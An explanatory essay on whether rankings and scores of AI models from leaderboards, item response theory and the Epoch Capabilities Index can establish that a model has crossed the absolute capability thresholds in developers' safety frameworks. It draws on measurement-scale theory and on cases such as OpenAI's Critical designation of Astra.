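# Can Relative Benchmark Rankings of AI Models Identify Absolute Capability Thresholds?

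## Scores, rankings and capability thresholds

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right, and a ranking puts models in order of score. Several developers also publish safety policies containing capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, described in words, at which the developer must add safeguards. People mostly use benchmark results to compare models, but whether a model reaches a threshold does not depend on what other models can do. How far comparisons can show whether a model has reached a threshold is partly a question of measurement theory, and psychologists were debating a similar question long before language models existed.

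Suppose a developer's new model beats the previous one on every test, and the previous one was below some capability threshold. The new model may be only slightly better and still well below the threshold, or it may be far past it. The test results show which model is better, but the developer has to decide whether the new one has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 over Astra, an unreleased model. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity, and has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the Critical threshold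 for cybersecurity in more detail. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has yet reported) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

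OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Internal evaluations of Astra showed a significant advance in coding and cybersecurity, and on 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further evidence and evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. For more than three weeks, then, OpenAI knew that Astra was a large advance but did not know whether it met the threshold.

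### From score to capability, and from capability to danger

Capability here means the unobserved quantity that a model's scores reflect, treated for simplicity as a single number. A threshold is a level of capability. A cutoff is the number used to represent that threshold on a particular scale, such as 80% on a certain set of hacking exercises. Safety policies mostly state thresholds in words, so someone then has to choose the cutoffs.

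Getting from a score to a judgement about danger takes two inferences, and either can fail while the other holds.

A score may not show the capability a test was designed to measure, because the model may be able to succeed in other ways. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from vulnerability research, the work of finding security flaws in software. The evaluator gives the model code with a flaw in it, and the model succeeds if it uses the flaw to obtain hidden information. If the model met that flaw in training, it may reproduce the solution from memory. If it did not, it may still look the flaw up online, and then the test measures skill with flaws that other people have discovered. A model that cannot find new flaws could therefore get the same score as one that can. Cutting off internet access prevents the model from looking the flaw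 up, but it also makes the test less like the real threat, because real attackers have the internet.

How dangerous a capability is depends on the world outside the model. Gekker and colleagues point out that malicious code that most basic security software would catch probably does little damage in a closely monitored network, even if it is impressive that a model wrote it. They therefore advise deciding first who might do what to whom, then working out which capabilities would make a critical difference to such an attacker, and only then setting the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. They want a threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure, to correspond strongly to the threat, and to be clear enough that experts who look at the results can agree on whether the model has passed it. They would rather debate its meaning during design than after the test.

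An alternative to capability thresholds is to limit risk directly. Aviation does this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. An equivalent for AI might cap the increase in the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and her co-authors consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. That seems sensible for now, but it depends a good deal on whether anyone can tell when a model has reached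 a given level of capability.

### Three people and a high shelf

Suppose three people are measured back to back, and Ana is 10 centimetres taller than Ben, who is 5 centimetres taller than Chloe. Anyone who is at least 170 centimetres tall can reach a nearby shelf. The measurements fit heights of 160, 150 and 145 centimetres, in which case nobody can reach the shelf, but they also fit heights of 190, 180 and 175 centimetres, in which case everybody can.

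Measuring the differences more precisely would not reveal anyone's height. Neither would adding people to the group, if each newcomer is compared only with the people already there. Statisticians call a quantity identified when the data and the stated assumptions fix its value, so that no two different values would produce the same data. Here, only the differences in height are identified. Noise and small samples are separate problems, which more data of the same sort would solve.

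An anchor can solve this problem. An anchor is an observation or assumption that ties a point on the scale to something known independently of the ranking. If Ben measures 172 centimetres against a wall chart, then Ana is 182 and Chloe is 167, so Ana and Ben can reach the shelf. Seeing Ben take a book down from the shelf would also show that he and Ana, who is taller, can reach it, without any measurement in centimetres, but it wouldn't settle whether Chloe can. Sometimes much vaguer knowledge is enough. If Ana is 35 centimetres taller than a fourth person, who is certainly at least 140, then Ana is at least 175 and can reach the shelf.

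Finding the threshold is harder in AI than in this example in one respect, because we already know how tall a person must be to reach the shelf. Even if a developer could place a model on an absolute scale, they would still have to find out how high on that scale a model must be to start compromising "hardened real-world critical systems".

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Much of what people know about AI models is less informative than differences in centimetres, and the standard vocabulary for how much less comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. He was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether human sensation can be measured. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed to count any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement, and then to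 ask how the numerals can be changed while keeping the scale useful for its purpose. The more changes a scale allows, the less information its numbers carry. At the bottom Stevens put nominal scales, such as the numbers on football players' shirts, which are only labels.

An ordinal scale records order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral gets a higher number. Any transformation that preserves the order is allowed, so squaring every (positive) hardness number, or stretching the top of the scale and squeezing the bottom, would leave the scale as good as before. The size of the gap between two hardness numbers therefore has no meaning of its own.

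On an interval scale, such as temperature in Centigrade or Fahrenheit, the differences between values are meaningful. Multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding another constant converts one such scale to another, as from Centigrade to Fahrenheit. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Centigrade become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, which are also equally spaced. The conversion does not preserve ratios, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50.

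A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only permitted change is multiplication by a positive constant, as when converting inches to feet. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

These scale types give a way to check claims. Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965) proposed judging a statistic by whether statements about it stay true under every permitted transformation of the scale. The same test works for a cutoff. If "this plank is longer than that one" is true in feet, it is also true in inches, but "this plank is longer than 6" is true of a two-foot plank in inches and false in feet. So a cutoff without a unit has no meaning, even on a ratio scale, the most informative of the three. Everyday cutoffs work because they come with a unit that can be traced to a public standard.

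A cutoff can also be defined by comparison with a particular object. Whether something is longer than a door doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, and a ranking is enough to tell whether a model is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If safety policies set their thresholds at named models, rankings would be enough to apply them. But OpenAI's Critical threshold describes something a model must be able to do, and a ranking alone doesn't show how high a model must rank to be able to do it.

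As a count of solved tasks, a benchmark score is on a ratio scale, since 40 correct answers are twice as many as 20. As a measure of capability, it is on a much weaker scale, because going from 40% to 50% may take a small or a large improvement, depending on how hard the additional tasks are. A table that Stevens published in 1959, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal, along with street numbers and the hardness of minerals. It lists standard scores (scores restated as distances from the average) as interval, with a question mark.

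Statisticians have never all agreed about this. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who use the scheme to guide the design of statistical software ignore both the early criticisms and several decades of work on data analysis. Stevens himself thought that most scales widely used by psychologists were ordinal and that averaging them was, strictly speaking, improper, but he conceded that doing so often led to fruitful results. The dispute is mainly about which calculations to allow, and it doesn't have to be settled before asking whether a claim about a threshold would still hold if the scale changed.

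### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Ranking by raw score is also difficult in practice because different models have been run on different benchmarks. Older models were never tested on the newer benchmarks, and newer models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Educational testing has long had the same problem with pupils who take different exams. One way to handle it is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test takers' ability and test items' difficulty together.

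In the simplest version, each test taker has one number for ability and each question has one number for difficulty, on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, and rises with it along an S-shaped curve. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. With the most common curve, the logistic, a test taker succeeds about 73% of the time when their ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, about 88% when it is two units above, and about 27% when it is one unit below. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. Two people who answered different questions can then be placed on the same scale, provided that enough other people or questions link them.

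Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the statistical model predicts exactly the same answers. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose where the scale starts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, uses a model similar to item response theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each AI model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Each benchmark is treated as a question with its own difficulty and slope. The slopes differ because scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability on some benchmarks and over a wide range on others. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, a choice it describes as arbitrary. Centigrade also rests on two fixed points, but people know independently that water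 freezes at one and boils at the other. An ECI of 150 means "as capable as GPT-5", so one has to find out separately what GPT-5 can do.

Epoch AI warns in its explanation of the index that absolute values are meaningless by themselves, though comparisons between models are meaningful. It claims that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This amounts to claiming an interval scale. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an ECI value into the expected score on each benchmark. These curves would help place a threshold if someone knew what score on one of the benchmarks indicated a dangerous ability.

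### Thresholds in late 2026

The question matters because developers base major decisions on these levels. Under OpenAI's framework, a system that reaches High must have safeguards, and Astra needed stronger ones because it was designated Critical. Setting a threshold too high may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while setting it too low needlessly holds back a useful one.

OpenAI assessed Astra under the April 2025 version of its framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds originally set out in it.

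In November OpenAI proposed perplexity as a numerical measure that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values mean better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published some of the company's internal measurements as a first step and suggested that the metric should inform common safety standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and describes it, when used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds.

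Perplexity is a definite number once everyone agrees on the text to predict, but its weaknesses suggest that it does not solve the problem of measuring absolute capability. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* gives Pachocki's own list of them. Developers test on different data, and the metric does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, makes models far more capable without changing their perplexity, so two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do. Perplexity also has a floor, at an unknown level, and Pachocki expects small improvements near it to go with larger leaps in intelligence. If so, equal improvements in perplexity correspond to unequal gains in capability, and the sizes of those gains are unknown.

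OpenAI also wants limits on how smart AI becomes "relative to people", but its proposal does not give a perplexity value for any such limit.

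## What comparisons between models determine and what they leave open

A numerical limit on AI would be useful only if people knew what the number meant. Most scales for comparing AI models come from fitting a formula to the results of contests or benchmarks. One can test how much those results determine by changing the fitted numbers and checking whether the formula still predicts the same results. If it does, the results don't identify the numbers.

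### Contests between two models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, see two answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analysed about 1.37 million of these comparisons between 129 chatbots. The usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo published in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. Chess players' Elo ratings rest on the same formula. Each competitor has a strength, which is a positive number, and the chance that competitor i beats competitor j is

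P(i beats j) = a_i / (a_i + a_j)

where a_i and a_j are their strengths.

If chatbots X, Y and Z have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and X beats Z four times in five. If the strengths were 40, 20 and 10, the chances would be 40/60, 20/30 and 40/50, which are the same. Any constant that multiplies every strength cancels because it appears on both the top and the bottom of each fraction. The votes can therefore show that X is twice as strong as Y, meaning that its odds of beating Y are two to one, but they can't show that X has a strength of 4.

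Leaderboards usually work with the logarithms of strengths, which turn ratios into differences. The natural logarithms of 1, 2 and 4 are 0, 0.69 and 1.39, and those of 10, 20 and 40 are 2.30, 3.00 and 3.69. Multiplying every strength by ten has added 2.30 to every logarithm and left the gaps alone. If x_i and x_j are the logarithms, which I'll call scores, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x_i − x_j))

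This is the logistic curve from item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question, so the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Ameli and colleagues show this freedom using the Fisher information matrix, a table of how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values, which statisticians use to work out how precisely the data determine the scores. Suppose X and Y have met 90 times and X has won 60. The matrix then has the rows (20, −20) and (−20, 20), where 20 is the number of contests times X's chances of winning and losing, 90 × 2/3 × 1/3. Raising either score alone worsens the fit, but raising both by the same amount leaves it unchanged, because the two entries in each row cancel. Such a matrix is called singular, which means that it has no inverse.

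Margins of error normally come from the inverse of the matrix, but this matrix is singular and has no inverse, so X's score has no finite margin of error by itself. The gap between X and Y has a standard error of 1/√20, or about 0.22. With 900 contests that would fall to about 0.07, but the matrix would still be singular. Ameli and colleagues prove that the same is true for any number of competitors. The votes on 129 chatbots can therefore fix at most 128 independent numbers, such as the gaps between neighbours in the ranking. Fixing all 128 requires a chain of contests linking every chatbot to every other. If two groups had never met, shifting all the scores in one group by the same amount would not change any prediction about the contests that took place.

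Anyone who publishes a single list of scores has to choose a reference point. Bradley and Terry made the strengths add up to 1, Chatbot Arena's developers fixed the score of one chatbot, and Ameli and colleagues set the average score to zero. These choices add no information about the chatbots. When the average is set to zero, adding a strong chatbot lowers the other chatbots' scores even though their performance hasn't changed.

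A gap of one unit always means odds of about 2.7 to 1, but only because the formula assumes a fixed amount of randomness in each vote. Ameli and colleagues also fitted versions, based on work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the randomness can differ from pair to pair. In these versions, doubling both every score and the spread of the randomness leaves every prediction unchanged, so they had to choose a unit as well as a starting point.

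### Models against benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also leaves both choices open. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

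where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ is the logistic curve. If the slope is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the benchmark as the opponent.

If a model has a capability of 2.6 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 2, the difference between capability and difficulty is 0.5. Multiplying it by the slope gives 1, which the logistic curve converts to a score of about 73%. As in item response theory, adding the same number to the capability and the difficulty does not change the score. Halving the capability and the difficulty, to 1.3 and 1.05, and doubling the slope to 4 also leaves the score at 73%, because the difference of 0.25 times 4 is again 1. Making the same change to every model and every benchmark leaves all the predicted scores unchanged.

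Even the direction of the scale is undetermined, because reversing the sign of every capability, difficulty and slope would put the best models at the bottom and still give the same predictions.

There are no other freedoms as long as the curve stays the same. Suppose two sets of numbers, one marked with a dash, predict the same scores on a benchmark. Each score between 0% and 100% comes from only one point on the logistic curve, so α′(C′ − D′) must equal α(C − D) for every model. Rearranging gives

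C′ = (α/α′)C + (D′ − αD/α′)

The slopes and difficulties belong to the benchmark, so the multiplier and the added constant are the same for every model, and converting between the two scales is like converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* objects that educational testers have tended to assume this kind of straight-line conversion, partly because of the tradition that Stevens's work reinforced, even though the formulas themselves are not linear. The objection is fair for more complicated formulas, but for this one the straight line follows from the algebra.

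To settle the numbering, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The formula would otherwise contain 255 unknown quantities (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes), so this leaves the 253 reported in the paper. A capability of zero on this scale is the level at which the formula predicts a score of 50% on WinoGrande, not a complete lack of capability. The estimates changed very little when the researchers used other benchmarks instead. They call WinoGrande an anchor, but fixing its difficulty at zero only numbers the scale, unlike measuring Ben against the wall chart.

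The published index fixes its scale by setting two models' values instead of a benchmark's slope and difficulty. In the paper's units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The index assigns them 130 and 150, so 0.84 units become 20 points, or about 24 points per unit. On this rough conversion, GPT-4's 1.60 becomes 125 and WinoGrande's 0 becomes about 87. GPT-5's number is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the first scale and 20% higher on the second, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

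The proportions between gaps are the same on both scales. OpenAI's o1-mini, at its high reasoning setting, is slightly more than halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on each. Ho and colleagues suggest reading the index this way, in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", because a capability of 2.6 means little to anyone. They admit that this helps only to a limited extent, since it is hard to say which tasks a model two jumps ahead of today's best could do. They also try converting capability into the length of human tasks, which uses information from outside the scores.

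Some research already depends on gaps in the ECI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models tested in academic papers were behind the best model available at the time. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, which the paper compares with the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of about 1.3. Unlike the 10.45 points, this ratio does not depend on the unit that Epoch AI chose.

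Other indices use other conventions. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the ECI's method to agents that do computer science research. It sets the score of one model, Kimi K2.7, to zero and assigns ten points to each unit of log-odds, so a score of 20 on this index is not comparable to an ECI of 20. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates capability to adjust the price of AI services for their quality, and notes that the arbitrary origin and unit of its capability scale do not affect the price index. A quality adjustment can have this property because the estimated price per unit of capability falls in proportion as the units get smaller.

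Conventions can also change after people have started using the numbers. Epoch AI fits its index to all the data together, so a new result for one model may slightly shift the values of models with no new results. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two calibration points. A rule that mentions a particular ECI value would therefore need to specify the version of the index.

### What makes the intervals equal

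A bare ranking contains much less information than any of these scales. It is only ordinal, so the sizes of the gaps mean nothing.

Fitting a formula may not solve this problem, even though the data then include odds or scores as well as order. Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024), in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, say that any order-preserving transformation of the ability scale in item response theory produces an equally valid model, so distances on the scale have no inherent meaning. *The Bit Scale* illustrates this with a three-question test. Passing the abilities through an S-shaped curve squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, but everyone keeps their place in the order and the same chance of giving each answer. The curves that relate ability to the chance of a right answer change shape drastically.

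This is consistent with the claim that the only freedoms are a shift and a change of unit, because that claim assumed that the curve stays the same. The Bradley-Terry model can be written on two scales that have different curves, one using strengths and the other using their logarithms. X is 2 above Y and Y is 1 above Z in strength, but the two gaps are equal in logarithms. Both scales give the same probabilities, each with its own formula.

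The same thing happens with the ECI's formula. One can replace every capability C with e^C, and every difficulty with its exponential, and rewrite the formula so that it gives the same scores. Here are three of the models that Ho and colleagues list, on three scales:

| Model | WinoGrande at 0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 | Exponential of the first scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125 | 5.0 |
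| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 138 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 | 14.2 |

On the first two scales, the step from GPT-4 to o1-mini is larger than the step from o1-mini to GPT-5. On the third, it is smaller, at only about 40% of the total distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. No benchmark result could show which scale is correct, because the predicted scores are the same on all of them.

An assumption about how scores grow favours the first two scales. Ho and colleagues suppose that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard for it, and they use the logistic curve as a smooth version of this. They add that scores generally follow a roughly S-shaped path over time and as developers use more computing power. On the resulting scale, two gaps are equal if they multiply the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same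 amount. This is a clear and fairly natural meaning for "equal", but the researchers chose it. Epoch AI itself cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI, and the danger a model poses could well be one of them.

In an appendix to the paper, Ho and colleagues test a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% in place of the logistic curve. The two curves can give different relative gaps between models. If three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark, the logistic curve spaces them equally, but the straight line makes the second gap (15 percentage points) only about two-thirds the size of the first (23 points).

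The data barely distinguish between the straight line and the logistic curve. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, while AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for comparing formulas, slightly favoured the logistic. The researchers conclude that both did similarly well in cross-validation, which tests a formula on scores held back from the fitting. This supports the method's predictions more than its intervals, because two curves can fit about equally well and still space the models differently. Using many benchmarks helps, because a model near the top of an easy benchmark may be in the middle of a harder one, where both curves are close to straight. But the two curves are rather similar, so comparing them reveals little about more unusual ones.

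It is also hard to tell from contests between chatbots whether to use the logistic distribution or the normal distribution, which Thurstone used in his original version. If X beats Y two times in three, and Y beats Z two times in three, the logistic version predicts that X will beat Z 80.0% of the time, and the simplest normal version predicts 80.6%. It would take tens of thousands of contests to tell them apart. Ameli and colleagues say researchers typically prefer the logistic because it tends to fit real data better and is easier to compute.

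Wallmark and colleagues propose a way to make distances meaningful. They measure ability in bits, a unit of information in which an event with a probability of one half counts as 1 bit and one with a probability of one eighth counts as 3. Their scale has an absolute zero and allows comparisons between formulas with very different curves. But the bits come from the answers to a particular test, so the zero is specific to that test and wouldn't by itself show what a model can do outside it.

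### Theories of capability

The curve is only one of the assumptions needed to infer capability from scores. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is, usually without saying so. Most AI evaluations report average accuracy, which in effect treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory takes account of which questions a model got right. Other theories from educational testing replace the single number with a set of skills and specify which skills each question requires.

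Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to seven open-source models, using eight tasks with several wordings of each question. Average accuracy and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order but produced different gaps between them. One Qwen model came first by both methods on a task about whether words belong to a category, but its lead was much larger under item response theory because it had done well on the harder questions. The model was equally accurate on a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability there was lower because the questions were easier.

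The skill-based theories differed in another way, over why the models did badly at recommending films. Under one theory, this could be explained only by poor social reasoning. Another theory also allowed for poor knowledge of the world, and its estimates of the same models' social reasoning were markedly higher.

Jo and Wilson also describe a problem that resembles the shift in the Bradley-Terry model. Rewording a question can change an AI model's performance systematically. If a benchmark asks each question in only one way, a capable model hurt by the wording may get the same score as a less capable model helped by it. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to assume something about the wordings, for instance that their effects average out to zero, and then test enough of them. Jo and Wilson accept that some people use benchmarks only as quick guides for engineering, or to predict how a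 model will do in practice, but they argue that even these uses involve assumptions about which variation matters. They ask evaluators to state these assumptions, though they don't think any one theory is best.

The ECI is based on the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is not literally true. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than their formula predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On a benchmark that uses images, the Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. The weight of each benchmark is also partly arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence without changing any model's answers.

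Choices like these can change even the order of models. When Ameli and colleagues compared rankings from 12 versions of their formula, the top chatbots' positions were stable, but lower-ranked chatbots moved more.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

But suppose everyone agrees on the data and the theory. Adams, Fagot and Robinson proposed testing a claim by whether it stays true under every change of scale that the data allow. The claim that X is above Y always passes this test, because every allowed change preserves the order.

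Claims about the relative sizes of gaps, or about changes in pace, remain true under a shift, which adds the same amount to every model's score, and under a change of unit, which multiplies every gap by the same factor. They can become false under other order-preserving transformations, as the exponential scale showed. If Z, Y and X came out a year apart, the pace of progress doubled when measured in strengths but stayed constant when measured in logarithms.

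None of these changes preserves the claim that X is above 160 if 160 stays fixed. If Epoch AI lowered every score by 20 points, a model at 165 would be at 145. Converting the 160 along with the scores would keep the claim true.

| Claim | Shift | Change of unit | Any order-preserving transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is above Y | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The gap between X and Y is larger than the gap between Y and Z | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
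| Progress doubled its pace | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
| X is above 160 | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

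## The argument that rankings cannot locate a threshold, and its limits

There is a valid argument that no ranking can show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A claim that a model is above 160 can become false when someone renumbers the scale, and comparisons between models can't show which numbering is right. But each of the argument's premises is false in some cases that matter, and in those cases a ranking can be quite informative.

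### The argument

The argument is easiest to state in terms of strengths, whose ratios give the odds that one model beats another.

1. The data depend on the models' strengths only through the ratios between them.
2. Something outside the data defines the threshold, so the cutoff stays put when the strengths change.
3. Nobody has observed anything that links the strengths to the threshold.
4. So, for any model, there is a common multiplication (one constant applied to every strength) that puts it above the cutoff and another that puts it below, and the data fit both equally well.

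To prove this, let a be the model's strength and T the cutoff. Multiplying every strength by 2T/a puts the model at 2T, above the cutoff. Multiplying every strength by T/(2a) puts it at T/2, below the cutoff. Neither multiplication changes any ratio, so both sets of strengths predict the same data, and there are no other observations to decide between them. On a logarithmic scale, the same proof works by adding a constant to every strength instead of multiplying.

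The two multiplications represent different guesses about how strong the models are, so the threshold stays the same under both, just as the height of the high shelf did not depend on which guess about the three people's heights was right. This differs from a change of units, such as converting planks from feet to inches, which would convert the cutoff as well.

Suppose the cutoff is 3 and the chatbots Z, Y and X have fitted strengths of 1, 2 and 4.

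| Multiplier | Strengths of Z, Y and X | Above a cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 2 | None |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | X |
| 2 | 2, 4, 8 | X and Y |
| 4 | 4, 8, 16 | All three |

Every row gives the same odds for every contest, so the results cannot rule out any answer that respects the order of the three chatbots. A ranking of n models without ties allows n + 1 answers, because the threshold can fall below all the models, above all of them, or in any of the n − 1 gaps between neighbours. The votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed cover 129 chatbots, so they allow 130 answers.

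Votes give the ratios between strengths as well as their order, but the ratios don't help locate the threshold. Knowing that X is exactly four times as strong as Z rules out none of the four rows. Ratios help only once someone has tied at least one strength to the threshold.

A ranking still rules out most ways of dividing models into those above and those below a threshold. Ten models can be divided in 1,024 ways, but only 11 of these are consistent with any given ranking.

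Fitting the data equally well doesn't make the 11 answers equally plausible. People often know something about the weakest model in a ranking because they have used it. As with the people at the shelf, a rough minimum for one model can be enough to put a much stronger one above the threshold. This doesn't refute the argument, because the third premise is false when people have such knowledge.

### A threshold that is one of the tests

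Now suppose the cutoff of 3 is the difficulty of a task the chatbots have attempted, and a policy sets its threshold at a 50% success rate. The task is rated on the same scale as the chatbots, as if it were an opponent, so X succeeds 4/(4 + 3) of the time, or 57%, which is above the threshold. Y (40%) and Z (25%) are below it.

Doubling the strengths no longer allows a different answer. If the task's difficulty stayed at 3, X's predicted success rate would rise to 8/11, or 73%, which would not match its actual results. To keep the predictions the same, the difficulty must also double, to 6, and X is then above it by the same ratio as before. The threshold scales with the models' strengths because the task is part of the data, so the second premise is false.

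The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works the same way. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, a model scores 50% on a benchmark exactly when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. An order-preserving change of scale must apply to both capability and difficulty, so a model above the benchmark on one scale is above it on every such scale. A ranking that includes tasks as well as models is therefore enough to show that a model has crossed this kind of threshold.

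For a stricter threshold, knowing that a model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty is not enough. With a slope of 2, a score of 80% requires a capability about 0.69 above the difficulty, so a model only 0.5 above it falls short. The data still determine whether a model meets the threshold, because any change in the unit of capability is offset by a change in the slope.

An evaluator can even use the formula to predict whether a model would cross the threshold without giving it the task, if enough other results connect the model to the task. For the hardest tasks, though, the prediction may underestimate the model, so running the test is safer. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most of the scores lie on the flat bottom part of the curve. If so, a model would start to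 succeed at such a task at a lower place on the index than the formula predicts.

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses gets about 25%, so a score of 50% is less impressive than it looks. The halfway point between guessing and a perfect score is 62.5%.

A good ranking can also locate a threshold without any absolute scale if the threshold is defined relative to other models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments that developers can sign, covers the general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. It quotes a relative definition from the European Union's AI Act, which defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". But read literally, this definition sets a threshold that rises as the most advanced models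 improve. A model could stop having high-impact capabilities because a competitor released a better one, even though it was still just as able to help someone build a weapon.

### What a success rate implies

A developer could avoid the problems with strengths by using raw success rates instead. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, so it is impossible to double every model's rate, since a model at 90% would have to reach 180%. The first premise is therefore false for success rates, and a cutoff of 80% on a given set of exercises divides the models into two groups without any further information.

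We still don't know how capable a model that scores 80% is, or how much danger that capability poses. The fixed ends of the scale, 0% and 100%, are limits on the test score and don't correspond to no ability or complete ability. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

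Anthropic has found it hard to decide in advance what test results would mean. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, describes its thresholds in words. One of them concerns systems that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be too cautious relative to the threshold that mattered. The 2026 version still does not specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

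*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a version of this problem that closely resembles the one with strengths. Suppose a model does well on a legal benchmark. Its success might reflect general legal reasoning, or only an ability to answer questions when the relevant law is in the prompt, or only an ability to recognise patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three explanations imply the same results on the benchmark, but they imply different results when the model has to find the current law and write a memo with citations. More questions of the same kind might not distinguish between them, just as more measurements of height differences wouldn't have revealed anyone's height.

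Reynolds takes the idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It also fits the contrived hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Because the observations fit both hypotheses, people need something else to choose between them, such as background knowledge or tests that vary the conditions.

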